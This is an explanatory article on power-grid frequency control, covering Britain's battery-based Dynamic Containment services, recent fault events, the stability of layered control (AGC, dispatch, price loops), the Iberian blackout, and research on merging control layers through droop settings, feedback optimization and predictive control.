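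Britain launched Dynamic Containment in October 2020. Watt-Logic's *Dynamic Containment* (2020) reported that the operator had accepted two batteries totalling 90 MW from six tenders. The operator said it needed the service because the grid had less inertia and was suffering larger and more frequent losses. It later added two services that act mostly on the smaller deviations before a fault. NESO's *Dynamic Services (DC/DM/DR)* gives the requirements for all three, and multiplying power by duration gives the energy a 50 MW contract could require.

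| Service | Latest start | Full delivery | Duration at full power | Energy for 50 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic Containment | 0.5 seconds | 1 second | 15 minutes | 12.5 MWh |
| Dynamic Moderation | 0.5 seconds | 1 second | 30 minutes | 25 MWh |
| Dynamic Regulation | 2 seconds | 10 seconds | 60 minutes | 50 MWh |

Any kind of equipment can compete for these contracts, but by March 2026 every provider was a battery. In early 2025, about 5,000 MW took part in the auctions, and NESO bought around 2,000 MW across the three services for each four-hour block. In September 2025, it bought an average of about 1,200 MW of Dynamic Containment against falls in frequency, and more than 1,600 MW for some blocks.

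### How batteries performed in real faults

Britain's most serious recent frequency event came before Dynamic Containment existed. On August 9, 2019, frequency fell far enough for relays to start disconnecting customers, and the event affected more than a million customers. Inertia was 210 gigawatt-seconds, about twice the minimum that NESO now considers acceptable. NESO has since simulated the same confirmed losses with today's services and found that frequency would have stayed above 49.5 Hz. The simulation also includes a program that adjusted or replaced oversensitive relays on small generators, so the improvement isn't due to batteries alone.

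The later record is better. On December 22, 2023, a fault on a link from France cut frequency to 49.55 Hz in four seconds. Several generators in Scotland then tripped, bringing the total loss to about 2 GW, according to Current±'s *IFA interconnector fault causes 49.2Hz frequency event*. NESO reconstructed the event and put the lowest point at about 49.3 Hz. It estimates that frequency would have fallen only 0.026 Hz further with 102 gigawatt-seconds of inertia instead of the actual 172.

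When a newer link to France failed on January 30, 2025, the grid lost about 1 GW and frequency fell to 49.62 Hz, according to Current±'s *GB France interconnector trip sees batteries step in*. NESO was holding about 1.5 GW of frequency services at the time.

A bigger loss, of 1.4 GW, occurred when a link from Norway tripped. Frequency fell to 49.59 Hz within two seconds and recovered within two minutes, according to Current±'s *Batteries step in after interconnector trips*. An executive at Arenko, which sells battery software, said that 1.5 GW of batteries could add power at the time. Energy-Storage.news' *UK loses 1.4GW of power in interconnector trip* also quoted an executive at Kraken, another software company, who put the response from contracted batteries at more than 450 MW. These figures may describe different groups of batteries, and both come from companies with a commercial interest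 in batteries.

On March 14, 2025, three generating units failed almost together, removing about 1.8 GW of generation. Frequency stayed above 49.5 Hz, but conditions were favorable. Inertia was 276 gigawatt-seconds, and frequency had been slightly high beforehand, at 50.12 Hz. NESO then simulated the event with much less inertia and a starting frequency of 49.85 Hz. Frequency still stayed above 49.2 Hz, the limit after a credible loss according to NESO's *Management of frequency during extreme weather (week commencing 22 June)*. But recovery to 49.5 Hz within a minute was difficult, and NESO concluded that the control room would have had to call on reserves.

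Batteries often respond faster than they have to. In measurements NESO published from an event in June 2025, one unit followed the fastest response on the monitoring chart, not the slowest one allowed. NESO reported the same pattern across the market. Still, Bell asked for more published evidence of how Dynamic Containment performs under a wide range of conditions. All of these events also involved inertia and other forms of response, so they show that the combination worked, but not how much the batteries contributed.

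Batteries handle only the start of the response to a fault. EDF Energy's *How NESO Keeps Electricity Supply Stable Using Balancing Services, Part 2* (2025) describes a hypothetical loss of 1.4 GW. Batteries stop the fall in frequency at 49.65 Hz within about two seconds, and power stations begin adding frequency response after seven seconds. Slower reserves replace the batteries over the next few minutes. Gas plants start after about 85 minutes and take almost two hours to replace all of the reserves. The control room sends its first instructions seconds after the fault, when the initial fall is already over.

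### One battery in several layers

A battery that can change its output within a second can also follow a five-minute instruction, or charge overnight and sell the energy the next evening. Its output is its planned schedule plus an adjustment in response to grid frequency. In 2021, Britain's operator planned to let batteries sell Dynamic Containment and take part in the balancing market during the same periods, according to Energy-Storage.news' *UK battery storage will be allowed to stack revenues*.

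Sharing equipment can speed up a slower service. On average, about 23% of the Dynamic Regulation that Britain buys against falls in frequency comes from batteries that are selling another service at the same time. Dynamic Regulation normally allows ten seconds, but NESO requires those batteries to deliver it at the faster of the two services' speeds. Control researchers have more ambitious ideas for combining primary and secondary control than this contract rule.

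A battery's other jobs affect how much it can help after a fault. A 50 MW battery that is already discharging at 30 MW can add only another 20 MW. If it is charging at 30 MW, it can add 80 MW by stopping the charge and discharging at full output. Its response is also limited by the energy it has left, which depends on how it has been used over the past few hours.

In an example from National Grid ESO's guidance, a battery with a contract for 50 MW of Dynamic Containment starts the day with at least 12.5 MWh, enough for 15 minutes at full power. During one half-hour, faults use up 10 MWh, leaving 2.5 MWh. The owner has to plan a recharge of at least 2.5 MWh per half-hour, but a new schedule can't take effect for more than an hour, so the battery stays at 2.5 MWh for an hour and a half. If another large fault came in that time, the battery could run at full power for only three minutes. Recharging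 to 12.5 MWh at the minimum rate then takes another two hours.

A response that began within a second has now changed the battery's schedule for three and a half hours. Other plants have to generate the energy to recharge it, so the response also changes what dispatch has to supply. Conversely, an owner who sells too much energy during the evening peak may have too little left for a fault that night. This conflict is much weaker for a steam turbine with a governor, because the fuel supply normally lasts far longer than any frequency event.

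Britain handles the problem with rules on how much energy battery owners must hold and how they recharge. An earlier service let owners recharge while frequency was close to normal, without announcing a schedule. National Grid ESO found that this harmed frequency quality and would be unmanageable at larger volumes. Under Dynamic Containment, owners must submit their recharging plans in advance and keep enough spare power to respond while they recharge.

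From July 31, 2026, UK rules link the availability that a battery's owner declares in the balancing market to the battery's ability to provide frequency services, as ESS News' *Ofgem approves rule changes for UK frequency response markets* (2026) reported. Ofgem rejected a proposal for graduated penalties on batteries that miss their availability targets. In December 2025, Texas instead began choosing energy and reserves together in its five-minute dispatch calculation, which also tracks each battery's charge.

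### What people still choose

In the first second, batteries have taken over work from spinning machines and governors, not from people.

Batteries have, however, reduced the need for some slower human decisions. When inertia in Britain would otherwise fall below the minimum, the control room reschedules generation so that more heavy machines are running. With a lower minimum, it does this less often. NESO estimated that lowering the minimum from 140 to 102 gigawatt-seconds would cut the annual cost of meeting it from £455 million to £101 million, while the bill for Dynamic Containment would rise by only about £0.3 million.

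People decided how low the minimum inertia should go, and the latest cut took more than a year to approve. NESO reduced the minimum to 120 gigawatt-seconds in 2024. In March 2025, it proposed a further cut to 102 and an extra 200 MW of Dynamic Containment. Four members of an industry panel voted for the plan and three abstained. Ofgem refused to approve it in December 2025 and asked for better evidence, then accepted it on May 28, 2026 (Ofgem, *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Authority Decision*, 2026).

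The disagreement was partly about how far to trust NESO's probabilities. NESO expected frequency to fall below 49.2 Hz once in seven years without the extra batteries and once in 23 years with them. Bell could not judge the 23-year figure from what NESO had published. The estimates are sensitive to the assumed rate at which several units fail together. NESO had previously assumed that this would happen, in a large but not extreme event, once in 20 years. After reviewing recent events, it changed this to once in about 16 months. That was the main reason its estimate without the extra batteries went from once in 27 years to once in seven.

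NESO also slowed the change. It had planned to go from 120 to 102 gigawatt-seconds in five weeks. Under the revised plan, it first goes down to 110 and watches the grid for at least ten weeks, which gives each control-room shift team two separate weeks of experience. It then does the same at 102, and can go back if problems appear.

Engineers also choose in advance the response curve that batteries will follow and the size of loss to prepare for. A model then calculates how much response to buy for the next day, using cautious assumptions that people chose, such as a starting frequency 0.15 Hz away from normal. During the day, the control room uses the same model to check whether it needs more. For now, staff can use this process to call only on the response that power stations must provide, but NESO is working to extend it to the battery services.

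A wrong setting can affect more sites than one plant operator's wrong decision. Bell pointed out that many batteries may use similar software and so could share the same design error. Testing should catch most of these errors and updates can fix them, but Bell wanted the system operator to have accurate models of the equipment and some control over how companies manage updates.

People also change the volumes when the grid behaves unexpectedly. Unexplained changes in power were pushing frequency outside its normal operating range, so in June 2026 NESO (2026) began buying roughly 200 to 400 MW more Dynamic Containment while it kept looking for the cause.

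## Why were the layers kept apart, and what goes wrong when they meet?

Each layer of grid control can work as if the layer beneath it has already settled, because the lower layer is faster. Automatic generation control, for example, corrects frequency without tracking how each governor's valve is moving. Batteries speed up the fastest layers and five-minute dispatch speeds up a slower one, and both change the gaps in speed that make this separation possible.

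### Letting the fast layer settle first

Someone using an unfamiliar shower can find the right temperature by turning the tap a little at a time and waiting after each turn. They need to know which way is hotter, but not how long the pipe is. If they don't wait, they react to water that left the tap before their last turn, and the temperature swings between too hot and too cold.

Control engineers use a branch of mathematics called singular perturbation to work out when this kind of patience is enough. It applies to systems with a fast part and a slow part, and has four steps:

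1. Hold the slow layer's instruction constant and check that the fast layer settles by itself.
2. Replace the fast layer with the value at which it settles.
3. Design the slow layer for this simpler system.
4. Run the slow layer slowly enough for the simplification to hold.

The second step removes most of the detail. According to Dall'Anese and colleagues, a full model of a realistic transmission network can easily have tens of thousands of variables that change over time. Their simplified model of AGC has one such variable for each operator's area.

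The designer of the slow layer may need to know very little about the fast one. Simpson-Porco (2020), in *Analysis and Synthesis of Low-Gain Integral Controllers for Nonlinear Systems*, points out that for a linear system with one input and one output, the designer only needs to know whether raising the input eventually raises or lowers the output. Systems with several inputs and outputs require a little more information.

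### An example with two loops

Suppose a power plant responds to instructions through two lags in a row, such as a valve and then a turbine. Each lag has a time constant *T*, so after a sudden change in its input, its output moves 63% of the way to its new level in *T* seconds. A slower controller compares the plant's output with a target and keeps adjusting the instruction until the error is gone. Engineers call this integral control, and AGC works the same way. The controller has a time constant *S*, so while the error stays at 1 MW, it changes the instruction by 1 MW every *S* seconds.

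If the plant responded instantly, the error would shrink by 63% every *S* seconds and would never oscillate, however small *S* was. The simplified model therefore gives no warning that a controller can be too fast. With both lags included, the behavior depends on the solutions of this equation:

*S* × *s* × (1 + *T* × *s*)² + 1 = 0

Each solution *s* describes one way the error can change over time. A negative real number means the error dies away steadily. A pair of complex numbers means it swings back and forth, and the swings grow if the real part is positive. The damping ratio measures how strongly the swings die away. It is 0 for swings that stay the same size and 1 at the point where oscillation disappears.

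| Slow controller's time constant | What happens to an error |
|---|---|
| *S* = 100*T* | It dies away without oscillating, with a time constant of 98*T* |
| *S* = 10*T* | It dies away without oscillating, with a time constant of about 7.5*T* |
| *S* = 4*T* | It overshoots slightly (damping ratio about 0.69) |
| *S* = *T* | It swings back and forth (damping ratio about 0.16), and each cycle is 36% as large as the last |
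| *S* = *T*/2 | It swings forever at the same size |
| *S* = *T*/4 | It swings, and each cycle is about twice as large as the last |

At *S* = *T*, the controller keeps raising its instruction while the plant is still responding to earlier ones. By the time the output reaches the target, the instruction is too high, so the output overshoots and the controller has to lower it. With five-second lags, each full swing takes about 42 seconds. Below *S* = *T*/2, every correction arrives so late that it makes the next swing bigger.

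The layers can come much closer together before anything fails. Oscillation starts when *S* drops below 6.75*T*, but the loop doesn't become unstable until *S* is less than a tenth of that. In between, the designer loses protection against mistakes. Suppose the real lags are two and a half times as long as the designer thought. A controller set at ten times the assumed lag is then really at 4*T* and still works well, but one set equal to the assumed lag is at 0.4*T* and is unstable.

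Only the ratio of *S* to *T* matters, so halving the lags helps as much as doubling *S*. A battery that makes primary control faster can therefore widen the gap between primary control and AGC, while a shorter dispatch interval narrows the gap between AGC and dispatch. Batteries don't always respond as fast as they could. A large battery or solar plant contains many inverters, and a central controller measures their total output and assigns each one its share. In the plants that Dall'Anese and colleagues cite, these controllers take measurements every 60 to 1,000 milliseconds, and communication adds another 9 to 750 milliseconds. Such delays can destabilize a plant's control loop that would be stable without them.

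### How slow AGC has to be

Grid operators have used AGC since the late 1940s, but the standard textbook analyses only worked out where the grid would settle, without proving that it would get there. Simpson-Porco (2020), in *A Dynamic Stability and Performance Analysis of Automatic Generation Control*, supplied a proof for several connected areas. In the simplest version of AGC, each area changes its total correction according to this rule:

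rate of change of correction = −ACE ÷ *τ*

Here *τ* is AGC's time constant. If ACE stays at −100 MW and *τ* is 64 seconds, AGC adds 100 MW of generation over 64 seconds.

The proof shows that if *τ* is long enough in every area, the grid has a single stable operating point and AGC brings every area's ACE to zero. This holds for any positive frequency bias (in the convention that writes it as a positive number), so a badly chosen bias makes AGC perform worse but does not make a slow AGC unstable.

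The result assumes that the grid settles by itself when AGC's instructions are constant and that each area has enough adjustable generation to cover its own imbalance. The model leaves out energy losses on the lines between areas and the small range of frequencies in which many governors don't react. The theorem guarantees that a long enough *τ* exists but doesn't give its value. In practice, according to the same paper, *τ* is between 30 and 200 seconds, while primary control settles in seconds to tens of seconds.

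Dall'Anese and colleagues compared the simplified model with a fuller one that included primary control. They connected two copies of a standard test network, set *τ* to 64 seconds in both and raised demand in one by 50 MW. After the governors' initial response, the two models agreed closely.

Engineers keep AGC slow for two reasons. They want smooth adjustments between one dispatch and the next, and they can't safely make AGC much faster because they don't know exactly how the grid responds and because measurements and instructions take time to arrive. Simpson-Porco quotes an earlier judgment that a faster AGC is "neither possible nor desired". Faster equipment could weaken the second reason, and some researchers now propose controllers that don't need such a wide gap between the layers' speeds.

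The time gap between AGC and dispatch is already narrow. In the simplified model, when the frequency bias matches the area's real response, AGC removes 63% of the remaining imbalance every *τ* seconds. Five minutes after a sudden imbalance, an AGC with *τ* = 100 seconds has about 5% of it left to correct, and one with *τ* = 200 seconds has 22%. After an hour, almost nothing would remain in either case. Five-minute dispatch can therefore begin while AGC is still correcting an earlier imbalance. This does not in itself make the grid unstable, partly because dispatch works mainly from forecasts rather than simply reacting to the latest error.

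### When prices react to the grid

A price can also act as a controller. If it rises when power is scarce, plants generate more and customers use less, which brings the price down again.

Alvarado, Meng and colleagues (2001), in *Stability Analysis of Interconnected Power Systems Coupled With Market Dynamics*, examined what happens if prices change quickly enough to interact with the movement of the generators. In their model, plants raise output when the price exceeds the cost of the next megawatt-hour, and customers use more when the next megawatt-hour is worth more to them than the price. Both adjust gradually, by between 1 and 20 MW per minute. The price falls when plants have put more energy into the grid than customers have taken out, and rises when they have put in less. No meter can measure this imbalance directly, so the model uses the average frequency error instead. The price therefore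 has the same role in the model as AGC has on real grids.

Tests of the model used a simplified New England network with 39 connection points and varied two settings that control how the price reacts. The network was stable by itself. With some combinations of settings, the market was also stable by itself, but the two became unstable when connected. In one such case, both the price and the rotation of the generators swung increasingly widely. With other combinations, the market was unstable by itself but became stable once connected to the grid. Testing the market and the grid separately can therefore miss an instability in the combined system or predict one that doesn't occur.

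The model differs greatly from present markets. Its price changes continuously, its cost curves are straight lines, and its market parameters are hypothetical. PJM and California set prices every five minutes and still use AGC, so their prices do not have to stabilize frequency from moment to moment. Alvarado and colleagues nevertheless wrote that their analysis applied to any market that adjusts prices quickly enough, and named these two as examples. The results are better read as a warning against removing the separation between pricing and frequency control than as a description of existing markets.

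Slow prices can cause trouble too. In *The impact of market clearing time and price signal delay*, Nutaro and Protopopescu extended Alvarado's earlier model to include prices that change only at set times and take a while to reach plants and customers. If either the interval between price changes or the delay is too long, the market becomes unstable because, as in the shower example, everyone reacts strongly to conditions that have already changed. Shortening the interval can therefore make a price loop more stable.

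### When customers follow the price

Customers' reactions to prices can be hard to predict. Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter (2011), in *Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing*, modeled a grid that passes its wholesale price on to customers. The operator knows what power costs to produce but not how much customers would use at each price. In the simplest version, the operator assumes demand in the next interval will be the same as in the previous one, and sets the price at the cost of supplying the last megawatt-hour. Customers change their demand in response to the price, so the forecast is wrong. The next price reflects the new demand, and customers react again.

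Whether this settles down depends on price elasticity, the percentage change in demand or supply when the price rises by 1%. For small changes:

next price error = −(elasticity of demand ÷ elasticity of supply) × present price error

Demand elasticity is given here as a positive number. Suppose the price is 10% too high, and supply has an elasticity of 1. If demand has an elasticity of 0.5, customers use 5% less than they would at the right price, so the next price is 5% too low. The one after that is 2.5% too high, and the errors keep shrinking toward zero. If demand has an elasticity of 1.2, the next price is 12% too low and the one after that is 14.4% too high, so the errors keep growing. Roozbehani and colleagues proved more generally that the price is stable if the ratio of demand elasticity to supply elasticity stays below one at every price.

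The price can become unstable even if only some customers see it. If customers with an elasticity of 1.2 make up a fifth of demand and the rest don't react, total demand has an elasticity of about 0.24. That is comfortably stable when the elasticity of supply is 1. But if supply is so tight that a 1% higher price brings out only 0.1% more power, the ratio of demand elasticity to supply elasticity rises to 2.4, and the price becomes unstable.

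Roozbehani and colleagues expected batteries and automatic appliances to make demand more elastic and so increase the risk of instability. Their model leaves out limits on what lines can carry and plants can produce, and any difference in cost between reserves and ordinary generation. The simple version also assumes a crude forecast, while an operator who could predict customers' reactions would not make the same error every time. If customers instead submitted bids showing how much they would buy at each price, the operator could choose supply and demand together without guessing. The research shows that fast pricing can destabilize a grid under certain rules, but it reports no case of this on a real grid.

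### Sudden steps when schedules change

Schedules can disturb frequency even without a feedback loop between them and the grid. When many European plants switch to a new output at the start of a trading block, supply and demand briefly differ. Engineers there call the resulting swings deterministic frequency deviations, because they happen at predictable times.

The size of the swing depends on how many plants change output at the same time and how strongly primary control responds. If a grid's plants and customers respond with a total of 20 GW per hertz, a sudden schedule change of 1 GW moves frequency by 0.05 Hz until slower controls correct it. Primary control has to use part of its capacity on a change that people planned the day before.

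Such changes may also set off oscillations, in which generators in different parts of a grid speed up and slow down against each other. The Electric Power Research Institute in the United States (EPRI, 2025) found a step of about 0.05 Hz in European frequency measurements at 12:30 on April 28, 2025, a few minutes before the Iberian blackout. EPRI listed three possible explanations: a change of market interval, an order to cut output, or plants disconnecting. In separate comments on the blackout, EPRI wrote that schedule changes at the top of the hour had contributed to oscillations in the past.

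Shorter blocks reduce both the size of these steps and the mismatch within each block. In this case, making the slow layer faster reduces the disturbance to the layers beneath it.

### PJM's overlapping instructions

PJM had a different problem. It sent plants new instructions before they had time to finish carrying out the old ones. According to *Five Minute Dispatch and Pricing* (Josyula, 2019), a presentation by PJM's independent market monitor, the dispatch program ran every three minutes and calculated targets for about 10 to 14 minutes ahead. Dispatchers approved only some of the solutions, but the figures for January to May 2019 still work out to one new set of instructions about every three and a half minutes.

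In June 2020, PJM began running the program automatically every five minutes, but it kept the ten-minute target. A plant might get an instruction at 12:00 to reach 150 MW by 12:10 and another at 12:05 to reach 130 MW by 12:15, so it would reverse direction halfway through the first change.

A dispute followed over which price to pay during the overlap. PJM had been calculating prices for about ten minutes ahead but applying them to the current five-minute interval. In July 2020, it proposed to apply each price to the interval it was calculated for. FERC's *Order Accepting Tariff Revisions* (2020) sets out the arguments.

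The market monitor objected that plants would follow a new instruction while earning a price from an old one. Suppose the 12:00 calculation forecasts tight supply at 12:10 and sets a price of $40 per MWh. At 12:05, a new calculation forecasts plentiful supply, sets a price of $25 for 12:15 and lowers the instructed output of a plant that costs $30 per MWh to run. The plant still earns $40 from 12:05 to 12:10, so it makes $10 on each extra megawatt-hour it produces by ignoring the instruction. The monitor expected owners to do this, or to follow every instruction five minutes late. It also argued that the overlap made plants generate too much when demand was rising and too little when it was falling.

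PJM replied that its proposal paid plants the right price for the moment they were due to reach their targets. It considered the overlap normal because many plants constantly raise and lower their output as conditions change.

The monitor and PJM also measured alignment differently. The monitor calculated that prices had matched the current instructions 69.6% of the time under the existing rules and would match them less than 10% of the time under PJM's proposal. PJM answered that the monitor compared prices with instructions at the time they were sent, although the instructions were for ten minutes later. PJM's comparison better tests whether a price reflects the conditions it was calculated for. But the monitor's comparison is more relevant to an owner deciding whether to obey an instruction, because the owner makes that decision while the instruction is in force.

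The monitor wanted PJM to shorten the target to five minutes, so that each instruction would end as the next began. It pointed out that PJM had cut the target from 15 minutes to 10 in 2017 without lengthy testing. PJM said it needed to study how a further change would affect reliability, but by October it had presented plans to make that change.

FERC accepted PJM's proposal on October 13, 2020, calling it an incremental improvement and encouraging PJM to continue with the longer-term changes. By law, FERC had to judge whether the proposal was reasonable, not whether the monitor's alternative was better.

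As in the two-loop example, a slower layer here acts again before the faster one has finished. But the consequences at issue were wrong prices, poor incentives and some inaccurate generation. Neither side argued that the overlap would make frequency unstable.

### The Iberian blackout

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 on April 28, 2025. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, set up a panel of 49 experts, led by engineers from two unaffected operators, to investigate. According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing on the panel's findings, this was the first blackout in Europe caused by excessive voltage.

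Operators control voltage separately from frequency. Frequency is nearly the same across a whole region, but voltage differs from place to place. It depends on reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment and the grid without delivering net energy. Voltage falls where equipment absorbs reactive power and rises where lines are lightly loaded.

On the morning of the blackout, Spanish and French operators had to damp oscillations on the grid. Their measures worked, but they also reduced the flow on some lines, which raised the voltage. The voltage was still within the permitted range, but Spain's upper limit was 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in Portugal, which left little margin before plants would disconnect to protect themselves.

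Several controls that should have held the voltage down were weak. Some conventional plants did not absorb as much reactive power as the rules required, and faced no financial penalty for falling short. Many renewable plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, however high the voltage was. Spain also had shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, but staff had to connect them by hand. At 12:32, about 58% of the reactors' capacity was in use, and there was no time to connect the rest.

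Between 12:32:57 and 12:33:17, about 2 GW of solar and wind generation in Spain disconnected in three groups. The plants had been absorbing reactive power, so losing them pushed the voltage up further and made more plants disconnect. By 12:33:21, the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected too. Automatic systems cut off customers to save the grid, but they could not stop a collapse caused by high voltage.

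The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the panel's conclusion that Spain and Portugal would have fallen out of step with the rest of Europe even with much more inertia. The panel called ineffective voltage control the key phenomenon, so the blackout is not evidence that merging layers makes a grid collapse.

But the panel did find that fast changes in output had contributed. When a plant that absorbs reactive power in fixed proportion to its output cuts that output, it absorbs less reactive power and the voltage rises. Some plants had no limit on how quickly they could cut output, and their output sometimes changed about as fast as if a piece of equipment had been switched on or off. The people connecting reactors could not keep up.

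The briefing does not explain why plants changed their output targets, but prices are a possible reason. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* cites the panel's earlier factual report, which linked rising renewable generation that morning to falling day-ahead prices. Low prices can give an owner a reason to cut output, but they do not prove that any particular owner did so. The Spanish grid operator, REE, also reported that voltage had been stable overnight until 6:00, when it began to fall as the exchange with France changed. That timing suggests that schedules can affect voltage, but the fall came more than six hours before the blackout, which was caused by a rise in voltage.

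The panel's recommendations mostly concern voltage: better control by generators, different protection settings and emergency systems that can handle fast voltage changes. ENTSO-E (2026) also called for market mechanisms to stay within the grid's physical limits.

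## How can one calculation do the work of several layers?

When the timescales of two layers get too close, engineers can slow one layer down or replace both with a single calculation. On a small grid, they can sometimes merge the layers just by choosing different settings for primary control.

### Droop settings that find the cheapest mix

A microgrid is a local network that can disconnect from the main grid and run by itself. Its inverters usually follow droop control, the same rule a governor follows. Dörfler, Simpson-Porco and Bullo proved in *Breaking the Hierarchy* (2014) that, with suitable settings, droop control also divides the load at the lowest cost, which economic dispatch normally does.

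The proof uses the fact that frequency settles at the same value across the whole network. Each inverter's extra power is then:

extra power = *D* × fall in frequency

Here *D* is the inverter's droop setting. Suppose *u* kilowatts of extra power from a source cost ½*αu*² per hour, so the next kilowatt costs *αu*. If engineers make each inverter's *D* inversely proportional to its source's *α*, the next kilowatt costs the same everywhere, as in the cheapest ordinary dispatch. Frequency then works like a price that every inverter can measure locally.

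For example, suppose two sources have cost coefficients of 1 and 2 cents, and the load rises by 30 kilowatts. Droop settings in the ratio 2 to 1 give 20 kilowatts to the cheaper source and 10 to the other. The next kilowatt then costs 20 cents from either source. The total is $3.00 an hour, compared with about $3.38 for an equal split.

The reverse is also true. Any stable droop settings that keep the sources within their limits are the cheapest choice for some set of costs. So engineers who make bigger sources respond more are treating those sources as cheaper, even if they didn't intend to.

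Droop control leaves frequency away from its normal value, so Dörfler and colleagues added a secondary controller in which each inverter compares its correction with those of its neighbors. They simulated a 37-node test network with 16 sources after a sudden change in one load. When each source corrected frequency independently, frequency recovered quickly but the sources shared the load inefficiently. When the sources compared corrections with their neighbors, frequency recovered about as fast and their marginal costs became equal. The stability proof does not require secondary control to be slower than primary control.

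These proofs cover networks without loops and behavior close to the operating point, and they leave out limits on how fast sources can change output. Large transmission grids have loops, and their lines can reach capacity. When a line is full, prices need to differ on its two sides, and a single shared frequency cannot provide different prices.

### Feedback optimization, step by step

Feedback optimization deals with full lines by giving each limit its own price. Unlike ordinary dispatch, a feedback optimizer has no forecast. It measures the running grid and moves every plant a little way toward lower cost, over and over. In a version that Dall'Anese and colleagues set out for a grid, each round has five steps:

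1. Measure the area control error (ACE) and the flow on each monitored line.
2. Raise the balance price if the area is generating too little, or lower it if the area is generating too much.
3. Raise the congestion price of any line whose flow exceeds its limit. If the flow is below the limit, lower the price, but never below zero.
4. Move each plant's output in the direction that the prices and its own costs indicate.
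5. Cut back any target that is beyond what the plant can do, and send out the targets.

The fourth step uses the cost gradient, which is how much total cost changes with each plant's output. For a single congested line, and leaving out some smaller corrections:

change in output ∝ balance price − cost of the next megawatt-hour − (effect on line × congestion price)

Suppose a cheap plant sends 110 MW to a city over a line rated for 100 MW. The line's congestion price rises, and the cheap plant reduces its output. This leaves the area short of power, so the balance price rises and a more expensive plant in the city generates more. If the next megawatt-hour costs $20 at the cheap plant and $35 at the city plant once the line is back to 100 MW, the prices settle at $35 for balance and $15 for congestion. At those prices, neither plant gains by changing its output. The controller reaches the same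 result as a dispatch program without needing a figure for the city's demand, because any change in demand shows up in the measurements.

The controller still needs figures for how much an extra megawatt from each plant eventually changes the ACE and the flow on each line. Engineers can calculate these from a model of the network or estimate them from data.

The second step is almost the same as AGC, which also keeps a running sum of the ACE. Dall'Anese and colleagues show that AGC already solves a simple cost problem. Giving one unit twice another's share of the correction is equivalent to assuming that its cost coefficient is half the other's. Feedback optimization replaces these fixed shares with actual costs and adds the line limits.

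Even with AGC and dispatch merged this way, the usual stability proofs still require the optimizer to run slower than the grid's primary control. Dall'Anese and colleagues list delayed communication, periodic measurements and plants whose capabilities change as open problems.

They also describe a more cautious design that keeps the separate dispatch calculation. The controller then calculates the smallest adjustment to the schedule that brings the ACE to zero and eliminates any line overloads. If the schedule already does both, the controller doesn't change it.

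### A one-hour test of the merged controller

Dall'Anese and colleagues simulated a full merger of AGC and dispatch on a modified version of the 39-node New England test network. Their version had three areas, seven conventional generators, eight inverter-based plants and three AI data centers whose demand kept changing. The merged controller could also continuously adjust the scheduled exchanges between areas, which operators once fixed for an hour. It sent more power toward the area with the higher balance price.

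They compared it with a layered system that had primary control, AGC and a new dispatch every 15 minutes based on a forecast. Both systems faced the same demand for an hour and had a time constant of 21 seconds.

The root-mean-square frequency error fell from 144 to 93 millihertz, and the typical ACE fell from 66 to 53 MW. Compared with an ideal controller that knew future demand, the layered system cost $289 more over the hour and the merged one $90 more. The layered system's excess cost grew during each 15-minute interval as its schedule went out of date, and the next dispatch only partly corrected this.

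But the merged controller had trouble staying within line limits. The cheapest way to run a grid often uses all of a line's capacity, so any error can push the flow over the limit. The layered system minimized cost less exactly, which happened to leave some room below the limit. To get the same protection, the merged controller needs a safety margin, with its limit set somewhat below the real one. The table measures violations in megawatt-hours, so a line that is 10 MW over its limit for six minutes adds 1 MWh.

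| Controller | Safety margin | Cost above the ideal | Violations of the real limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layered system | None added | $289 | 9.4 MWh |
| Merged controller | None | $90 | More than 9.4 MWh |
| Merged controller | 3% | $111 | 8.2 MWh |
| Merged controller | 10% | $171 | 4.2 MWh |

With a margin of 3% or 10%, the merged controller was both cheaper and safer than the layered one. Raising the margin from 3% to 10% cost another $60 and avoided 4 MWh of violations, or $15 per MWh. Someone has to decide whether avoiding those violations is worth that price.

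The comparison probably overstates what merging would achieve on a real grid. Many markets already dispatch every five minutes, so their schedules have less time to go out of date. The layered system's AGC also adjusted only conventional generators, while the merged controller could use every plant. AGC can include inverters, which might have closed part of the gap without a merger. The test conditions were also severe. Even the better result, 93 millihertz, is almost twice the 50-millihertz step that EPRI noticed in European frequency before the Iberian blackout.

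### Estimating the disturbance

A different design by Dall'Anese and colleagues merges primary and secondary control. Its controller uses a model to calculate the size of the disturbance, whereas AGC corrects errors without identifying their cause.

The controller continually predicts the grid's frequency and compares the prediction with the measured value. If frequency falls faster than predicted, load must have been added or generation lost, and the controller adjusts its estimate of the shortfall until the prediction fits. It then signals the inverters to supply that amount. On a 50 Hz grid with 100 gigawatt-seconds of stored energy, for example, an initial fall of 0.25 Hz per second means a shortfall of about 1 GW.

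If the model is exact, the estimate can settle as quickly as primary control without making the grid unstable. In a simulation on the modified New England network, the controller used the frequency at one point and divided the correction equally among five inverter plants. It quickly restored normal frequency after a sudden disturbance.

This speed depends on a more accurate model than AGC needs. If the grid in the example had 200 gigawatt-seconds of stored energy, the same fall would mean a loss of 2 GW, and the controller's first estimate would be only half that. The controller would keep correcting itself, but it would lose some of its speed advantage. It also needs more measurements when load can change unexpectedly in more places, although it can treat a tightly connected area as a single load.

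In this design, AGC still corrects any remaining error over the following minutes and moves the work from the inverters to large generators.

Strenge, Schultz and colleagues (2020), in *A multiplex, multi-timescale model approach for economic and frequency control*, kept the layers separate but let the slow one learn from the fast one. In their simplified model of a small grid, the dispatch for each hour depends on how much the automatic controls had to intervene in the same hour the day before. Sharing information between the dispatch controllers did not improve the results in the cases they tested, because the local control actions already reflected the pattern of demand. A learning rule like this could replace some routine forecasting without speeding up dispatch.

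### Economic model predictive control

Feedback optimization searches for the cheapest steady operating point and leaves the path there to faster controls. Model predictive control plans the path as well. Oil refineries and chemical plants have used it for decades. The controller uses a model to predict the next few minutes or hours, chooses the best sequence of actions and carries out only the first one. Then it takes new measurements and plans again.

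These plants usually have control layers much like those of a power grid. A slow program calculates the most profitable operating point, a predictive controller moves the plant there, and local controllers adjust the valves and heaters. Economic model predictive control merges the upper two layers. It directly minimizes the cost of running the plant, instead of the distance from a target set by another program.

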